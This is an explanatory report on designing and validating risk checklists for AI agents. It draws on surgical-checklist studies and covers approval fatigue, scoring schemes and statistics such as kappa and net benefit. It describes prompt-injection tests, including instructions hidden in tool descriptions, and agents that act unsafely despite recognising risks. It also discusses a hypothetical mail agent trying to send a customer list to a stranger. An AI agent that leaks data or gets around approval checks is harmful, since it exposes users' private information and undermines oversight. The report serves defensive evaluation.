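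Automatic review in Claude Code is a safeguard, but it also encourages people to give an agent more freedom. In the experiment described earlier, it let through 11 percent of dangerous commands, while people let through 86 percent. Agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under human review. Anthropic reports that users of automatic review on its business plans submit about 25 percent more code changes. If dangerous commands increased by the same proportion, most of the safety benefit would remain, although the amount of code an agent submits is a poor measure of the damage it could do.

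### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a well-studied safety check whose results varied. It has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, antibiotics, and a count of the sponges.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They compared 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 from afterwards. Each hospital had a local project leader and support from management. The researchers told each local team about weaknesses they had found, helped with training, and visited every site.

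The results encouraged hospitals around the world to adopt the checklist. In 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals, half from before each hospital introduced the checklist and half from after.

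| | Eight hospitals, before and after | Ontario, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, 7.0% | 3.86%, 3.82% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant, even though the province's hospitals soon reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations. An official who saw only the compliance figures could easily have assumed that Ontario was getting the benefits seen in the eight hospitals.

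Defenders of the checklist blamed the way Ontario had introduced it. In Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, the surgeon Bryce Taylor and three co-authors, two of them from the Scottish government, argued that the study had measured the results too soon, that the many low-risk operations in the data could hide a benefit for riskier ones, and that nobody had audited the compliance figures. Taylor, who had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, recalled having to remind some surgeons repeatedly to take the checklist seriously. The reply contrasted Ontario with Scotland, where every hospital had local champions and continuing support, and surgical deaths fell after the checklist was introduced.

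These are reasonable objections, but the data only partly support them. Urbach and colleagues also looked at emergency operations, where deaths fell from 4.51 to 4.12 percent, and that change wasn't significant either. Overall, their results are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, which allows for a modest benefit but not one as large as in the eight hospitals. Taylor and co-authors overstate the evidence for a benefit when they read a p-value of 0.07 as 93 percent confidence that 70 people died because surgeons had not used the checklist. A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, not how likely it is that a particular cause explains the difference.

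Later evidence gives some support to the argument about implementation. Infection Control Today reports a 22 percent fall in deaths after surgery at South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary programme to introduce the checklist. But hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may be better run in other ways. The eight-hospital study had no control group, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. *Safety of surgery* found that meta-analyses of this research agree that the checklist reduces deaths and complications, but that confidence in their results is critically low. The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, though nobody knows by how much.

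### Boxes ticked before the work is done

Several studies have compared what surgical teams record with what they do. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched videos of 45 operations at a hospital in Copenhagen. The medical records showed 89 percent of the checklist items as completed, but the videos showed only 47 percent. The observers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently checked for allergies got no credit. The gap in actual safety work may therefore be smaller.

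*The antibiotic checklist* also found that hospital staff had reported about 21 percent of items as done without doing them. It cites a British study of 294 operations in which teams did the check before the first cut as intended 38.5 percent of the time but claimed to have done it more than 95 percent of the time.

In *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) observed 51 operations at a large Canadian hospital and talked to the nurses. The nurses often ticked every box before the operation had begun, including the box for a final debriefing, which they agreed the teams never held.

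The nurses had practical reasons for ticking the boxes early. The hospital wanted every chart to be complete, and many nurses believed they couldn't close a chart without answering "yes". If someone left a box empty, the system might report an error weeks later to a nurse who hadn't been in the room for that step. Asking the surgeon what had happened could lead to an argument. At the time, nobody audited the figures the hospital reported.

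Patients whose surgical teams complete a checklist may do better, but that doesn't prove the checklist is responsible. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed one in only 39 percent of operations. After the hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death fell by 77 percent for patients whose teams had completed it, but did not fall for the others. Urbach and colleagues suspect that much of this difference comes from which patients were in each group. For example, a team trying to save a dying patient may have no time for a checklist.

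### What carries over to AI agents

A surgical checklist reminds people to take steps, while an agent checklist classifies agents, so the surgical results don't show how much an agent checklist would reduce harm. Even a checklist that finds the dangerous agents prevents leaks only if someone then restricts or fixes those agents.

A mistake with an agent checklist can also add risk, because a security team that passes a dangerous agent may give it access to data it would not otherwise have had. A surgical team that skips its checklist usually leaves the patient facing much the same risk as before.

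Checklists for AI agents can also differ from what people actually do, at least for some questions. Software can read the setting that answers "Does the agent have permission to send mail?" But "Does the owner check every message?" is about a habit, so a "yes" can become false without anyone changing the form. The hospital studies give reason to doubt this second kind of answer.

The hospital example in Facey and colleagues' study also suggests that the form should accept "no" and "don't know" without creating extra work for the person answering, and that the question should go to someone who can see what happens. A manager who approved an assistant six months ago may not know whether its owner still reads the drafts.

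### Human approval and the Rule of Two

Meta says the Rule of Two deterministically reduces the severity of risks. That description is fair when Email-Bot loses the ability to send mail, because the assistant can't use a tool it doesn't have. But a design in which a person reviews its drafts also passes, and the reviewer will catch only some of the dangerous ones. Meta does warn that satisfying the rule isn't a "finish line" and recommends several layers of defence.

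Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention after too many requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of permission requests, and Anthropic, which published it, later reported 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 percent of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

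The experiment with planted commands is better evidence, because participants should always have refused those commands and seldom did. But they were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own code.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for automating these decisions. One is that developers answering permission requests have to make dozens or even hundreds of security decisions a day while trying to do something else. The other is that fewer interruptions let the agent work on long tasks by itself, which also makes the product more useful.

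By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of users had at some point avoided permission requests by turning off the checks or telling Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some users had also written rules that let the agent run any Python program without asking, which in practice allows almost any action. A checklist that recorded "user approves commands" when the team installed the agent would be wrong for many of these sessions. Automatic review ignores such broad rules while it is on, so users' existing rules can't disable it.

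A checklist that gave full credit for both automatic and human review would greatly overstate their combined effect. In the experiment, automatic review missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. People caught only 6 of those 116, compared with the 16 or so they would have caught if their refusals had been independent of the automatic decisions. Using both safeguards would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

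Human approval can still be useful despite these results. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of automatic review on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, it missed 17 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the system recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic acknowledged that automatic review might be a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

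A checklist should ask how many approval requests the owner handles each day and whether each one shows the recipient and attachments. Even a careful owner controls only the actions that require approval. OpenAI points out that approving outgoing messages doesn't remove an agent's access to sensitive records or stop it from disclosing them by another permitted route.

### Decimal scores and coloured grids

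A numerical score can create false confidence by looking more precise than it is. OWASP expects organisations to use AIVSS scores when deciding whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it, so misunderstanding a decimal can lead to the wrong decision.

Email-Bot, which has a CVSS of 6.0, scored 7.7 when its ten risk factors added up to 4.5. If one assessor's factors had added up to 3.5 and another's to 5.5, the scores would have been 7.4 and 8.1. This difference of 0.7 comes entirely from the assessors' judgment, and it is nearly twice the effect of adding human approval.

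OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, so a team also can't claim to have halved its risk because it halved a score. Suppose one in 1,000 agents scoring 4.0 leaked data, compared with 100 in 1,000 of those scoring 8.0. Moving an agent from 8.0 to 4.0 would halve its score but reduce its risk of a leak by 99 percent. If the leak rates were 50 and 60 in 1,000, the same change would reduce the risk by only 17 percent.

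Replacing decimals with broad bands solves one problem but can distort how risks compare. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that the coloured grids many organisations use to combine likelihood and severity can give a smaller risk the higher rating and put very different risks in the same category.

A simple risk grid can create false confidence. Suppose the grid counts a likelihood of at least 50 percent as high and a loss of at least $50,000 as high. It rates an agent Low if neither is high, Medium if one is, and High if both are.

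| Agent | Chance of a loss | Size of the loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $35,000 | $14,000 | Low |
| B | 60% | $15,000 | $9,000 | Medium |
| C | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | Low |

The grid rates B above A even though A's expected loss is larger, and it gives A and C the same rating even though A's expected loss is 1,400 times C's. Cox finds that a grid can do worse than random choice when more severe harms tend to be less likely. AI agents may well fit this pattern, because companies usually put the tightest controls on the agents that could do the most damage. Finer categories would reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

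OWASP's advice to treat scores in the same band as equivalent is therefore a useful warning against relying on small decimal differences, but two agents rated Medium may not be equally dangerous. A team that has estimates of likelihood and loss should report them alongside the rating, preferably as ranges.

### What a checklist result should say

A result of "passed" has too little detail to be useful. OpenAI suggests describing an agent's "effective blast radius", meaning the harm still possible after its controls are in place. It also recommends identifying the most serious action an agent can complete before another person or system has to make another decision. For an assistant that can send one approved message at a time, this might be a single disclosure, but if its owner has approved all future messages, it might be disclosing the whole inbox.

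Here is how a team might record a pass for the supervised Email-Bot. The details are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | Passes the Rule of Two because the owner approves every message |
| Evidence | The team checked the permission settings; the owner refused 17 of 20 dangerous test drafts |
| Not assessed | The agent's own mistakes, false information in summaries, and changes to outside software |
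| Remaining risk | The owner may approve a dangerous draft; the rate of leaks in real use is unknown |
| Limits of the pass | One mailbox, at most 30 drafts a day, and no "always allow" setting |
| Expiry | After five weeks, or immediately if the model, tools, data access or approval settings change |

The entry for what the team did not assess keeps readers from treating a pass on prompt injection as a judgment about every kind of harm. The entry for remaining risk should give a number only if the company has records to support it. The company with 1,000 agents could write "10 of the 675 agents that passed leaked data within a year". A new company with no records would have to write "unknown", which is more useful than an invented percentage.

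The limits guard against risk compensation. The team tested an owner who handles up to 30 drafts a day, so the test doesn't cover the same owner handling 300. Connecting a second mailbox would also require a new check, even if none of the checklist answers changed.

A checklist pass needs an expiry date because agents change after they pass. OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different environment. Its example is a read-only connector that gains the ability to change data in an update. A team won't notice every such change, so the expiry date prompts a review even when the team has missed one.

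How often a company should repeat the checklist depends on how fast its agents change. Suppose that each week, 2 percent of the agents that passed undergo a change that would alter one of their checklist answers, and nobody reports it. About 10 percent of the results would be out of date after five weeks, 23 percent after three months, and 41 percent after six months. A company willing to accept one outdated result in ten would have to repeat the checklist every five weeks, unless it could detect the changes automatically.

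## How can a checklist be tested before and after it is used?

A company with no records has to write "unknown" for the remaining risk of an agent that has passed its checklist. To put a number on that risk, it must compare the checklist answers with what the agents later do. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates agents on twelve properties but applies the ratings only to seven illustrative profiles, and CERT/CC publishes its decision tables without test data. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested whether experts would reach the same AIVSS ratings, but it did not test whether high ratings predict harm.

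Medical researchers have more experience with such testing, since they publish thousands of prediction models a year. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items that a study of such a model should report. The list covers only reporting, so a poor study can satisfy it, but most of the items also apply to a test of an agent checklist. They add that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model". A test shows how well a model did on particular people at a particular time, and the next group may differ.

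### Fix the decision, the outcome and the time window

The team first writes down which decision the checklist will settle, for example whether an agent gets a full review before it runs. It then defines the outcome and the time window. A usable definition might be "the security team confirms that private data reached an unauthorised person within twelve months of scoring". Without a fixed window, an agent retired after three months without a leak would count as just as safe as one that ran for a year without a leak.

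The team should decide what counts as a leak before it looks at any results. Otherwise it could later classify a password in an internal log in whichever way makes the checklist look better. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to say where readers can find the study's protocol, or that they didn't prepare one.

The outcome used to test a checklist should be something the agent does, not something its model says it would do. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, asked older models whether certain actions were risky, and every model recognised more than 98 percent of the risks. When the same models worked as agents in those situations, none acted safely more than 26 percent of the time. A team that had only asked questions would have rated all of them as nearly perfect. The researchers had picked situations in which agents had already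 behaved dangerously, so these failure rates are higher than in ordinary use.

### Include agents that never ran

A checklist that decides which agents may run can't be fully tested on the agents already in use, because that sample leaves out the ones it rejected. The invented company from the previous section flagged 325 of its 1,000 agents, including 40 of the 50 that would leak data. If it had refused to deploy all 325, its records would cover only the 675 agents that passed, 10 of which leaked. It could calculate the leak rate among passed agents but not the checklist's sensitivity, because nobody would know how many of the refused agents would have leaked.

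Reviewing the flagged agents distorts the records in another way. If the reviews prevent 30 of the 40 leaks among flagged agents, the records show 10 leaks in that group and 10 among passed agents. The checklist's sensitivity then appears to be 50 percent instead of 80, and it appears lower still if the reviews prevent more leaks. Medical researchers have the same problem when doctors treat the patients a model flags, so TRIPOD+AI calls for studies to report what treatment patients received and how the study handled it.

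A team can avoid both problems by testing the checklist before it takes effect. The team scores every agent, seals the results, and lets its existing procedures decide what happens. Some agents will still be too dangerous to run, and developers will have abandoned others at the design stage. For these, the team can build versions with fake data and attack them.

Scoring 1,000 agents carefully takes a long time, and most of them are harmless. Once the outcomes are known, the team could score all 50 leaking agents and a random 100 of the 950 harmless ones. If the checklist flags 40 of the 50 and 30 of the 100, the sensitivity and specificity need no correction. But 57 percent of the flagged agents in the sample leaked (40 of 70), compared with 12 percent of those the checklist would flag among all 1,000. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains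 the correction for medical studies that sample in this way. Here, each harmless agent in the sample must count as 9.5 agents, so the 30 false alarms become 285.

### Have two people score each agent

Two people should independently answer the questions for each agent without knowing whether it leaked, because an assessor who knows about a leak may look harder for the property that would explain it. Whoever decides whether a leak occurred should not see the checklist answers.

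Simple percentages exaggerate how well two assessors agree, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR (2026)*, which introduces a benchmark for coding agents, gives the formula:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this invented example, two people assess 100 agents, and each says "yes" in half the cases where they disagree.

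| Question | Both say yes | Both say no | They disagree | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it read private data? | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Can it make payments? | 1 | 91 | 8 | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |

The assessors agree more often about payments, but kappa is much lower because so few agents can make them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports the same effect. When Gemini 3 Flash judged agents' behaviour, its kappa with human assessors was 0.85 for one common kind of violation but slightly below zero for two rare kinds. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the low values to the statistic, which a few disagreements can pull down when violations are rare. That explanation is fair, but the low kappa in the example also reflects a real problem. Of the nine agents that at least one assessor thought could make payments, the assessors agreed on only one.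 A team should therefore report the counts as well as kappa.

When answers have several levels, the team must also choose how much credit to give for near agreement. In *Beyond Training (2026)*, two people rated seven methods of AI governance on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and were one point apart on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 with no credit for near agreement, 0.63 with some, and 0.74 with the most generous of the three scoring methods. The researchers had chosen the most generous scoring method before comparing the ratings, so they could not pick the best number afterwards. They also warn that changing one rating would move the result by about 0.13, so seven items are far too few.

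Cohen's kappa requires the same two people to rate every item. According to *Measurement Without Validity (2026)*, almost no evaluation of AI agents meets this condition. A company whose assessors take turns can use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, as Aviv and colleagues did in a study of threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets agents pay for things. Eight experts each filled in the AIVSS factors for 15 of 25 threats, and the researchers calculated the scores. Two experts who rated the same threat put it in the same severity band 92 percent of the time. Alpha was 0.80, but with so few threats the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.98.

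Agreement between assessors doesn't make the score correct. Aviv and colleagues averaged the CVSS score and the sum of the agent factors, whereas version 0.8 of AIVSS uses the factors to raise the CVSS score. One of their threats, in which an attacker reuses a signed payment authorisation, has a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4.0. Averaging gives 6.3, which is Medium, while the version 0.8 formula gives 9.3, which is Critical. Assessors could agree on every factor and still not know which result is more accurate.

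Disagreements between assessors are useful for improving a checklist's questions. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework (2026)*, two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3 and gave identical ratings 60 percent of the time. They disagreed mostly where a document described a control, such as a vulnerability scan, but there was no evidence that software enforced it. An agent checklist could avoid this by replacing "Is there a control?" with "Which setting enforces this?"

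A second assessor can also catch plain errors. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as systems that carry out purchases and payments. Their scale gives "full transaction execution authority" the highest score for power to act, and a single highest score puts an agent in the top tier. Yet they give their example transaction agent the lowest score for power to act and place it in the middle tier. A second assessor using the same scale could easily have put it in the top tier.

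### Where the outcomes come from

A team can learn about harm from attack tests, incident reports and near misses, but each source gives a biased picture.

| Source | What it records | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tests | Attacks that work on a test version of the agent | Results depend on the testers' skill and persistence |
| Incident reports | Harm that someone noticed and reported | Hidden harm is missing, and closely watched agents look worse |
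| Near misses | Harm that a person or control stopped in time | Agents with more controls record more of them |

Attack tests are the quickest source of evidence and the only one that covers agents that never ran. The testers should be people who adapt their attacks to each agent, since fixed sets of attacks soon go out of date. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the team has to fix the number of attempts per agent in advance. If each independent attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, an agent will fail at least once in 39 percent of tests with 100 attempts, but in 99 percent of tests with 1,000.

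A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the competition's results. If the best testers all attack the flagged agents, the checklist will look better than it is, so the team should assign testers to agents at random. The competition also hid the models' names from participants, and testers likewise shouldn't know which agents passed the checklist.

The team also has to check that each attack reached the agent. *Labels Are Not Endpoints (2026)* describes an experiment with instructions hidden in the descriptions of an agent's tools. The experiment didn't go entirely to plan, and each run's label identified the attack the researchers intended, not the text the agent received. A team that relied on such labels could wrongly count an agent as having resisted an attack it never received.

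Incident reports record real harm but miss a great deal. MCP servers are programs that give agents access to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *VIPER-MCP (2026)* collected 39,884 of these servers but found only 63 usable public records of vulnerabilities. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile (2026)* directly tested 6,137 MCP servers for one kind of flaw, a failure to check who is making a request, and found it in 46.4 percent of them. The two studies used different collections of servers, and a flaw may never harm anyone, but the lack of a public record is still poor evidence that a server is safe.

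Near misses are more common than leaks, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose Email-Bot, the mail assistant from earlier sections, tries to send a customer list to a stranger and its owner stops it. The company can record this as a near miss. An unsupervised version would have leaked the list, perhaps without anyone noticing, and the company would have had no near miss to record. Counting near misses could therefore make the supervised version look more dangerous. It is fairer to compare near-miss counts between agents with the same controls and logging.

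A team testing a checklist needs to look for harm among the agents that passed it. *My Credentials, Please (2026)* describes a search for MCP servers that can reach files they shouldn't. A quick screen flagged 787 of 4,806 servers as able to use files although their category didn't suggest it. Running a flagged server in a sandbox can then confirm the problem. Testing the flagged servers shows how many alarms are false, but estimating how many dangerous servers the screen missed would require testing a random sample of the other 4,019.

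### How many agents the test needs

The number of harmful cases matters more than the number of agents. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80 percent to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, a team needs:

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 62 harmful cases

If 5 percent of agents leak data, the team will have to follow about 1,240 agents to see 62 leaks. If 2 percent do, it will need 3,100. Halving the margin of error to 5 points requires four times as many agents. The company with 1,000 agents and 50 leaks falls slightly short of the 62 needed, so the true value behind its 80 percent figure could be anywhere from about 69 to 91 percent.

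Medical researchers often want more cases than this. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 cases with the outcome and preferably 200. If 5 percent of agents have the outcome, that would mean testing 2,000 to 4,000 agents. They studied models that predict a probability, so a checklist with a yes-or-no result may need fewer. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that simulating the planned study gives a more reliable sample size than rules of thumb like this one.

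Few companies run thousands of agents, but several could pool their records if they used the same questions and the same definition of a leak. Attack tests need far fewer agents because failures are more common than leaks. If agents failed at the same 46 percent rate as the MCP servers, a team would get its 62 cases from about 135 agents. The team would then know how well the checklist predicts successful attacks, which may differ from how well it predicts leaks.

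A clean record can also be misleading. If none of 300 passed agents leaks data, the true leak rate could still be about 1 percent, because at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of seeing no leaks at all. Dividing three by the number of agents gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. To rule out a rate above 0.1 percent, a company would need about 3,000 passed agents without a leak, and it would have to be confident that it would have noticed any leak.

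### Choose competitors and test them fairly

A sensitivity of 80 percent is good only if nothing simpler or cheaper does better. The team should compare the checklist with:

- reviewing no agents;
- reviewing every agent;
- the single question that predicts best;
- logistic regression with shrinkage (a penalty on large weights);
- a boosted-tree model such as XGBoost;
- security experts who judge each agent without using the checklist.

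The first two need no data and are surprisingly hard to beat in some conditions. The experts should see the same information as the assessors and shouldn't know the outcomes. The boosted-tree model will probably do badly with only 50 leaks to train on, but if it clearly outperforms the checklist, the checklist is missing something important.

The team has to settle anything it adjusts, including the checklist's cutoff, before it sees the test cases. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and colleagues tested their attack-blocking rules both ways. On runs they had held back, the rules let 87.1 percent of harmless runs proceed. When they built the rules from all the runs and tested them on the same ones, the figure was 95.1 percent. They ran the second test to give their rules the same information as two rival defences had. But the higher figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, is a poor guide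 to how the rules would handle unfamiliar tasks.

Holding back a random half of the agents is also an easy test, because both halves come from the same months and the same developers and face the same attacks. A harder test is to set the rule using agents from the first half of the year and check it on agents from the second half. The hardest is to check it on agents from a developer who had no part in designing the checklist and may understand "sensitive data" differently.

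Test results can differ greatly from one developer's system to another. *Who Pays the Price? (2026)* tested prompt injection on two web-browsing agents. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser but changed it by less than one point on BrowserUse. A company that had tested only BrowserUse might have concluded that the choice between these models hardly matters.

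Competitors that estimate a probability need accurate probabilities as well as good ranking. *Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two models for predicting prostate cancer. One ranked patients by risk more accurately, but its probabilities were somewhat inaccurate, so ranking alone couldn't determine which model doctors should use. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give an extreme case. If someone divided all of a model's probabilities by ten, the ranking would stay the same, but a patient with a 40 percent risk would be told 4 percent and might refuse a biopsy.

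### Compare them by net benefit

Decision curve analysis, which medical researchers introduced in 2006, puts the benefits and costs of a rule on one scale. The result is the rule's net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of harmful agents the rule flags, FP is the number of harmless agents it flags, and N is the total number of agents. p is the risk at which a review is just worth doing.

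Suppose a review takes 40 hours and prevents half of all leaks, and the company loses 1,600 hours of work to each leak. Reviewing an agent that would otherwise leak saves 800 hours on average, so a review breaks even when the risk of a leak is 40 ÷ 800, or 5 percent. If reviews prevented every leak, they would break even at 2.5 percent. With a break-even risk of 5 percent, failing to review an agent that would leak is 19 times as bad as reviewing one that wouldn't. With a break-even risk of 1 percent, it is 99 times as bad.

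With p at 5 percent, the checklist that flagged 40 leaking agents and 285 harmless ones has this net benefit:

40/1,000 − 285/1,000 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.040 − 0.015 = 0.025

The checklist therefore has the same net benefit as finding 25 leaking agents per 1,000 with no wasted reviews. Reviewing every agent finds all 50 leaking agents but wastes 950 reviews, and its net benefit is 0.050 − 0.050 = 0, the same as reviewing none.

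The table also includes two other values of p and an alternative rule based on a single question. In this example, that rule flags 35 of the leaking agents and 200 of the harmless ones.

| | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review everyone | 0.040 | 0 | −0.056 |
| Single question | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Checklist | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.008 |

When p is 1 percent, the checklist is worse than reviewing every agent, because 1.5 percent of the agents that pass still leak data. If a 1 percent risk justifies a review, those agents should be reviewed too. When p is 10 percent, the single question does better than the checklist because it raises fewer false alarms. The checklist is the best of the four only when p is between about 1.5 and 5.6 percent.

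People in the same company may reasonably disagree about p. A security manager might choose 2 percent and a product manager 8 percent. Vickers and colleagues recommend a rule if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable values. No rule in the table has the highest net benefit all the way from 2 to 8 percent, so the two managers would have to narrow the range before they could choose a rule.

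The net benefit should also account for the effort of filling in the checklist. Vickers and colleagues account for the burden of a medical test by asking how many people a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If a security team would fill in at most 500 checklists to find one leaking agent, it should subtract 1/500, or 0.002, from the net benefit. At a p of 5 percent, this lowers the checklist's net benefit from 0.025 to 0.023. The single question takes less time, so it might then have the higher net benefit. If a questionnaire were so long that the team would complete at most 40 to find one leak, subtracting 1/40, or 0.025, would leave no net benefit.

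The figures are uncertain because they depend on only 50 leaks. If the checklist's sensitivity were really 69 percent, the bottom of the range above, its net benefit at 5 percent would fall to about 0.020, which is still better than reviewing everyone or no one. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. The uncertainty matters more when the team can postpone the decision and collect more data.

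### Test for gaming after the announcement

The team can run all of these tests before developers know the rule. Once developers know it, some will change their answers, so the team should score the agents again a few months after the announcement. It also needs a second measure that developers can't easily influence, such as the permissions that software reads directly from each agent's account.

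Suppose that before the announcement, the forms and a check of permissions both flag 325 agents. Afterwards, the forms flag 200 and the permissions check flags 290. Judging by the forms, 125 agents have become safer, but only 35 fewer agents have the dangerous permissions. The other 90 still have those permissions, though their forms no longer flag them.

Where software can't check an answer, the team can attack a random sample of agents that recently went from failing to passing. If the attacks succeed as often as before, the changes were probably cosmetic. The team should also recalculate sensitivity from the new answers, since the figure calculated before the announcement no longer applies.

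### Find out whether the checklist reduces harm

To measure the checklist's effect on harm, the team has to compare similar groups with and without it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach? (2026)* made this kind of comparison for a different safeguard. Its controlled study compared three ways to control an agent's actions, with 113 participants who were not software professionals.

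Comparing leaks before and after the checklist's introduction is easier but less reliable, because models and attackers change in the meantime. A staggered introduction avoids this problem. A company with twelve departments could introduce the checklist in three of them each quarter, in random order. In the second quarter, six of the twelve would have the checklist, and all twelve would face the same new models and attacks. Every department would have the checklist within a year, which makes the plan easier to accept than leaving some without it.

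The drawback is that trials need many agents. If the checklist halved the yearly leak rate from 5 to 2.5 percent, a simple trial would need about 900 agents in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A staggered trial by department would usually need more, since agents in the same department tend to resemble each other. The company with 1,000 agents could therefore find no clear effect even if the checklist prevented half of all leaks. It would be more likely to detect an effect on a more common outcome, such as successful test attacks.

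The trial should also record how many hours the reviews take and how much data each agent can reach, in case owners respond to a pass by giving their agents more access.

### Decide in advance when to test again

Some changes affect a single agent, and others affect the checklist itself. A change to one agent's tools, deployment or data access calls for new answers to the same questions, as both OpenAI and Liu and colleagues recommend. The team should test the questions themselves again when:

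- many agents switch to a new model;
- attackers start using a method that the original test didn't include;
- someone changes the wording of a question or the cutoff;
- the share of flagged agents changes sharply without an obvious reason;
- more passed agents leak data than the test predicted.

For the last of these, the team needs to set a trigger beforehand, because a few extra leaks could be bad luck. The company expects about 10 leaks a year among its passed agents, or 2.5 a quarter. Six leaks in a quarter would be a reasonable trigger, because if the checklist is working as well as before, only about 4 percent of quarters will have six or more. But if the leak rate doubled, only 38 percent of quarters would reach six. A yearly trigger of 16 leaks is more dependable, with about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 84 percent chance of detecting a doubled rate, although by then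 the checklist may have been passing too many dangerous agents for a year. The company could use both triggers to get an earlier warning, with a few more false alarms.
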